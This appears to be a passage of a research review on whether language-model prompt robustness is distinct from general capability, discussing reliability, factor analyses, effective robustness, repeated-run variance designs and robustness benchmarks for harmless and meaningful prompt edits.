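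Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between models that is not noise. If two robustness scores each have a reliability of 0.5, they will correlate at only about 0.5 even if they measure exactly the same trait. An accuracy score with a reliability of 0.95 could correlate with either of them at up to 0.69. A real trait can therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's test just because its scores are noisy.

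Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, also found that differences in robustness between models depended strongly on the kind of change made to the prompt, and they concluded that robustness is "not a single model trait". They tested four model families on three sets of objective questions and three sets of questions about opinions and values. They measured consistency as the share of an item's variants that received its most common answer. This averaged 0.91 under paraphrase and 0.41 when the answer options changed order.

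The figure for option order is suspiciously low, though, at 0.485 on the objective questions. An item's most common answer is at least as frequent as its correct answer, so the models' accuracy with reordered options could not have been above 48.5%, which would be poor for tests such as MMLU and ARC. The figure may be low because the analysis compared the letters of the chosen options instead of their contents. A model that always chose A would then appear more consistent than one that followed the right answer from B to D.

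### What factor analyses have found

Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden properties that could explain the correlations among many scores. If robustness is separate from capability, scores for different perturbations might form a factor of their own. No factor analysis of language-model benchmarks from 2025 or 2026 appears to include robustness scores.

The existing analyses mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single capability number predicts benchmark scores well. It also described a related analysis in which a second component separates strength in coding from strength in vision and mathematics. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) discussed robustness,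 but used the word to mean that the factors stay stable when the set of models changes.

A robustness score might well correlate with the dominant factor, but this would not show that robustness and capability are the same. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) points out that the dominant factor is often a proxy for model size, which could raise robustness and capability separately. Kearns's statistical model includes size explicitly, and an analysis of robustness should do the same.

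Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped under 11 concepts. Robustness was not one of them, but the study shows that a plausible distinction can be hard to detect in benchmark results. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning ranked the models in much the same way. The researchers also predicted individual answers, first assuming that each model has one ability for both benchmarks in a pair, then assuming a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Assuming separate abilities improved the score by 0.011 when a knowledge benchmark was paired with a reasoning benchmark, less than the 0.016 improvement when both were reasoning benchmarks.

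Most people would still say that knowing facts differs from reasoning about them. Current models may be good at both or bad at both because of how developers train them. Even if robustness failed the same test, training might still be able to change robustness alone, as Sadrieh's experiments suggest.

The method can detect a difference between abilities when one exists. Some benchmarks measure refusal, which is how well a model declines harmful requests, and others measure over-refusal, which is when it also declines harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind of benchmark tended to do badly on the other, and treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062.

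Desai and colleagues also found that using the same scoring format predicted similar rankings between tests about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did. Two robustness scores from multiple-choice tests might therefore agree because of the format, so a convincing test of robustness would need at least two formats.

### What "Safetywashing" showed

An older study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), compared a kind of robustness with general capability as part of testing whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. The researchers combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then correlated those scores with the models' results on safety tests.

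| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI (reasoning questions chosen because earlier models failed them) | 82% |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with typos, substitutions and paraphrases) | 66% |
| AdvGLUE++ (stronger changes to words) | 46% |
| Three tests of resistance to prompts designed to elicit harmful help | −28% to −43% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Handling altered text looked much like another capability, whereas more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting deliberate misuse. The models are long out of date, but this difference is a good reason to score tolerance of typos and resistance to attacks separately.

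The high correlation between AdvGLUE scores and capability is weak evidence that robustness and capability are the same. AdvGLUE scores a model by its accuracy on altered text, and a model that does well on ordinary questions will usually do well on altered ones too, even if its accuracy drops more than other models' accuracy does. The study did not correlate capability with the size of that drop.

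Ren and colleagues show how much this choice matters with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On MMLU, one common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. Another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds two quantities:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

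Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is its accuracy on answers with that confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. The second shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, just as within-item variance does. A tester who used only the Brier score could conclude that calibration is nearly the same as accuracy, and a badly chosen robustness score could mislead in the same way.

### Comparing a model with the trend

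Image recognition research offers one way to remove the effect of accuracy. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on other images. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard photographs to 75% on new ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the new photographs, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5.

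To compare such models fairly, the researchers fitted a trend to ordinary models. The trend, β, gives the accuracy we would expect on the new images from a model's accuracy on the standard ones. They then defined:

effective robustness = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on standard images)

If the trend predicted 69% for the first model and 79% for the second, their effective robustness would be +6 and −3 points.

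The same calculation works for prompts. A straight line fitted to Brittlebench's eight models gives the drop we would expect at each level of accuracy. The table shows four of them, in percentage points, rounded after the calculation:

| Model | Accuracy | Expected average drop | Actual average drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70b | 66.4% | 6.2 | 4.2 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.0 | 2.6 | +1.4 |
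| Llama 3.1-8b | 43.5% | 10.5 | 11.5 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-8b | 78.5% | 4.0 | 6.6 | −2.7 |

Llama 3.1-8b's low accuracy explains most of its large drop. Qwen-8b is the most fragile model after accounting for accuracy. The trend line is uncertain because Llama 3.1-8b is so much weaker than the other models that it largely determines the slope. A usable trend would need dozens of models.

Among image models, accuracy explained most of the apparent differences in robustness. On one set of new photographs, ordinary models scored almost exactly as their accuracy on the standard test predicted, and most techniques meant to improve robustness did not raise scores above that prediction. Training on larger and more varied datasets sometimes did, by up to about two points. This fits the view that robustness comes with mastery, although the finding may not hold for language models.

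Effective robustness can also improve when a model becomes less accurate on the new images. On a test that used the worst frame from a short stretch of video, models trained to resist deliberate tampering were 6.7 points above the trend on average. Yet among models with the common ResNet-50 design, such training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new images after an attempt to make a model more robust. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

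### Predicting failures in use

No study seems to have tested whether adding robustness scores to accuracy scores improves predictions of how often language models fail real users.

How much a separate robustness score could help depends on how often the perturbation occurs. For example, two models might both be 90% accurate on clean questions, while typos lower one's accuracy by 2 points and the other's by 20. If a tenth of users' questions contain typos like those in the test, the models will fail on 10.2% and 12% of all questions, so the second will fail about 18% more often. If only one question in a hundred has such typos, the failure rates will be 10.02% and 10.2%, and few users would notice the difference.

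Artificial perturbations may also be a poor guide to natural ones. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes, such as blur and added noise, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to new photographs. Runs of extra spaces and quotation marks could be just as unrepresentative of what people type. A proper test would collect real prompts, predict each model's failure rate on them from its clean accuracy, and check whether adding the robustness score improves the predictions for models not used in the fitting.

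### Separating wording from chance

Most of the robustness scores discussed so far mix the effect of wording with random variation between runs. To separate the two, testers can give every model every item in several wordings and repeat each combination several times. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes this kind of crossed design for language models that rate text. The design comes from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how much each condition of a test contributes to the variation in scores.

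If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly in one wording and a 50% chance in another, its average accuracy across the two is 70%.

| Part of the variance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All variation within the item | 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Chance when the same wording is repeated | average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Difference between wordings | 0.21 − 0.17 | 0.04 |

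Suppose the within-item variance, averaged over a whole test, is 0.06, and repeating the identical prompt produces a variance of 0.04. Then only 0.02 is due to wording. At 80% accuracy the total variance is 0.16, so 37.5% of it is within items, but only 12.5% is due to wording. A tester who ran each prompt once would get the 37.5% figure and could not tell how much of it was chance.

Repeated runs are essential for this reason, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which uses three runs per combination, also argues. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10–34% of the variance in models' output came from randomness within a model. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) found that two or three runs were enough to estimate how much each source contributed to the variance on a programming benchmark, although more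 runs made the average score only slightly more precise.

With so few runs, the measured variance tends to be too low. A model with a 50% chance of success will succeed in all three runs or fail in all three a quarter of the time, and would then look perfectly steady. Multiplying the variance between *R* runs by *R*/(*R* − 1), which is 1.5 for three runs, removes this bias on average.

The wordings must also keep the task, the answer format and the amount of reasoning constant, as Messing (2026) requires in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Otherwise a difference in results between wordings could come from a marking problem or from extra reasoning.

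### A test with stored facts

To test the strict claim about knowledge, researchers could apply this design only to facts that the models encode. They could identify these facts with Calderon and colleagues' passages, without using the questions under test. Two models might encode different facts, so a fair comparison would use only the facts they share. This would exclude few facts for leading models, because two models that each encode at least 95% of the facts must share at least 90%.

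The next step is to find models with equal accuracy. Researchers could match models on half of the facts and compare their robustness on the other half, because models matched on the same answers used to score robustness may have equal accuracy only by luck. Models with equal accuracy also have the same total variance, so differences in the variance due to wording would no longer reflect its arithmetic link with accuracy.

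Every model should answer the same questions. Wang illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, which has 164 problems. If two models each solve about half, their scores must normally differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

Models matched in this way might still differ in how much wording affects them. If the same models were also steadier under new wordings and in another answer format, robustness would be a separate property even for stored facts. If the differences were no larger than chance, the strict claim would have passed its hardest test so far. Testing both typos and clean paraphrases would show whether the answer is the same for each.

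### When the answer should change

A robustness score should not measure stability alone, because a model can be consistently wrong. Even if the score also requires correct answers, a model can be too stable, giving the usual answer to a familiar question when an important detail has changed.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for this failure in programming. They altered 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews, in up to ten cumulative steps. One series of edits deleted more and more of the text, another swapped a crucial word, such as "max" for "min", and a third replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms. Six models produced 11,853 programs, which the researchers ran against the original problems' tests.

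About 85% of the programs still passed with 90% of the problem description deleted, as long as the function's name remained. The experiment tested only three of the models. The name often reveals the task, and these published problems may have been in the models' training data. When the researchers replaced the name with a neutral word, the pass rate fell to 65%. The amount of deletion is also uncertain because, according to one passage, each step removed 10% of the *remaining* text. Ten such steps would delete about 65%, not 90%.

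A model can be robust to an incomplete prompt because it fills in the missing requirement from memory. Whether that is good depends on what the user wants. A programmer who left out half a sentence would be glad if the model guessed the task correctly, but the model may solve the published version of the problem instead of the user's.

The swapped words are a clearer test, since the program should change with the task. With the function name intact, 46% of the programs still passed the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as having adapted, although their conclusion says that fewer than half of the models did. Even 54% may be too high, because a program can fail the old tests without solving the new problem, and the models failed 8–15% of the problems even when they were unaltered. But some altered problems may have had the same correct solution as the original, so a program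 that passed the original tests wasn't necessarily wrong.

A robustness score therefore needs two kinds of edit, with a reference answer for each. Harmless edits should leave the answer alone, and small but meaningful edits should change it to a new correct answer. Consider three invented models:

| | Right under every harmless edit | Right after a meaningful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the familiar answer | 95% | 10% |
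| Reacts to every change | 60% | 70% |
| Distinguishes the two | 90% | 88% |

A score based only on harmless edits would rank the first model highest. Reporting both columns avoids this, just as testing for over-refusal identifies a model that looks safe because it refuses everything. For facts, the reversed questions in WikiProfile are already one kind of meaningful edit.

### Which uses need a separate score?

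Ashury-Tahan and colleagues advise putting less effort into separate robustness testing, which is reasonable when only average accuracy matters. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score, while everything involving the choice of prompt accounted for 2.7%. Four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A tester with a limited budget would therefore do better to add questions first and vary the prompt once the questions run out.

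This doesn't conflict with the large within-item variance in Brittlebench, because changes in individual answers largely cancel in an average. But those changes can still affect a user who asks one question and acts on the reply.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that evaluations should routinely measure reliability, but that the requirements should depend on how independently an agent works. An inconsistent coding assistant is mostly an annoyance if a programmer reviews every suggestion, but an equally inconsistent agent that issues refunds without supervision may give different decisions to two customers with identical cases. They suggest that an organisation could set minimum scores for moving an agent from a trial into regular use.

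| Use | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|
| Ranking models by average accuracy | No separate score, but several prompts if the budget allows |
| Drafts or code that a person checks | Mainly accuracy, with occasional robustness checks |
| Choosing between equally accurate models | Accuracy drops for the perturbations expected in use |
| Unsupervised decisions or actions | A standing robustness score with a minimum standard, including meaningful edits |
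| Surveys of a model's opinions or values | Consistency across wordings, since there are no correct answers |
| Brainstorming | Little weight on consistency, since variety is useful |

Where robustness merits its own score, the weak agreement between perturbations in Brittlebench is a reason to report a score for each kind of perturbation. A single average would have hidden that quotation marks hurt Qwen-8b's performance while extra spaces hurt Claude's.

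Testers can keep the number of answers manageable by starting small. A full crossed test of 500 questions in five wordings, with three runs each, takes 7,500 answers per model, compared with 500 for an ordinary test. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies the conditions expected in actual use. With 50 questions, the same design needs 750 answers. If changing the wording adds almost no variation beyond that between identical runs, the developer can use the rest of the budget for more questions.
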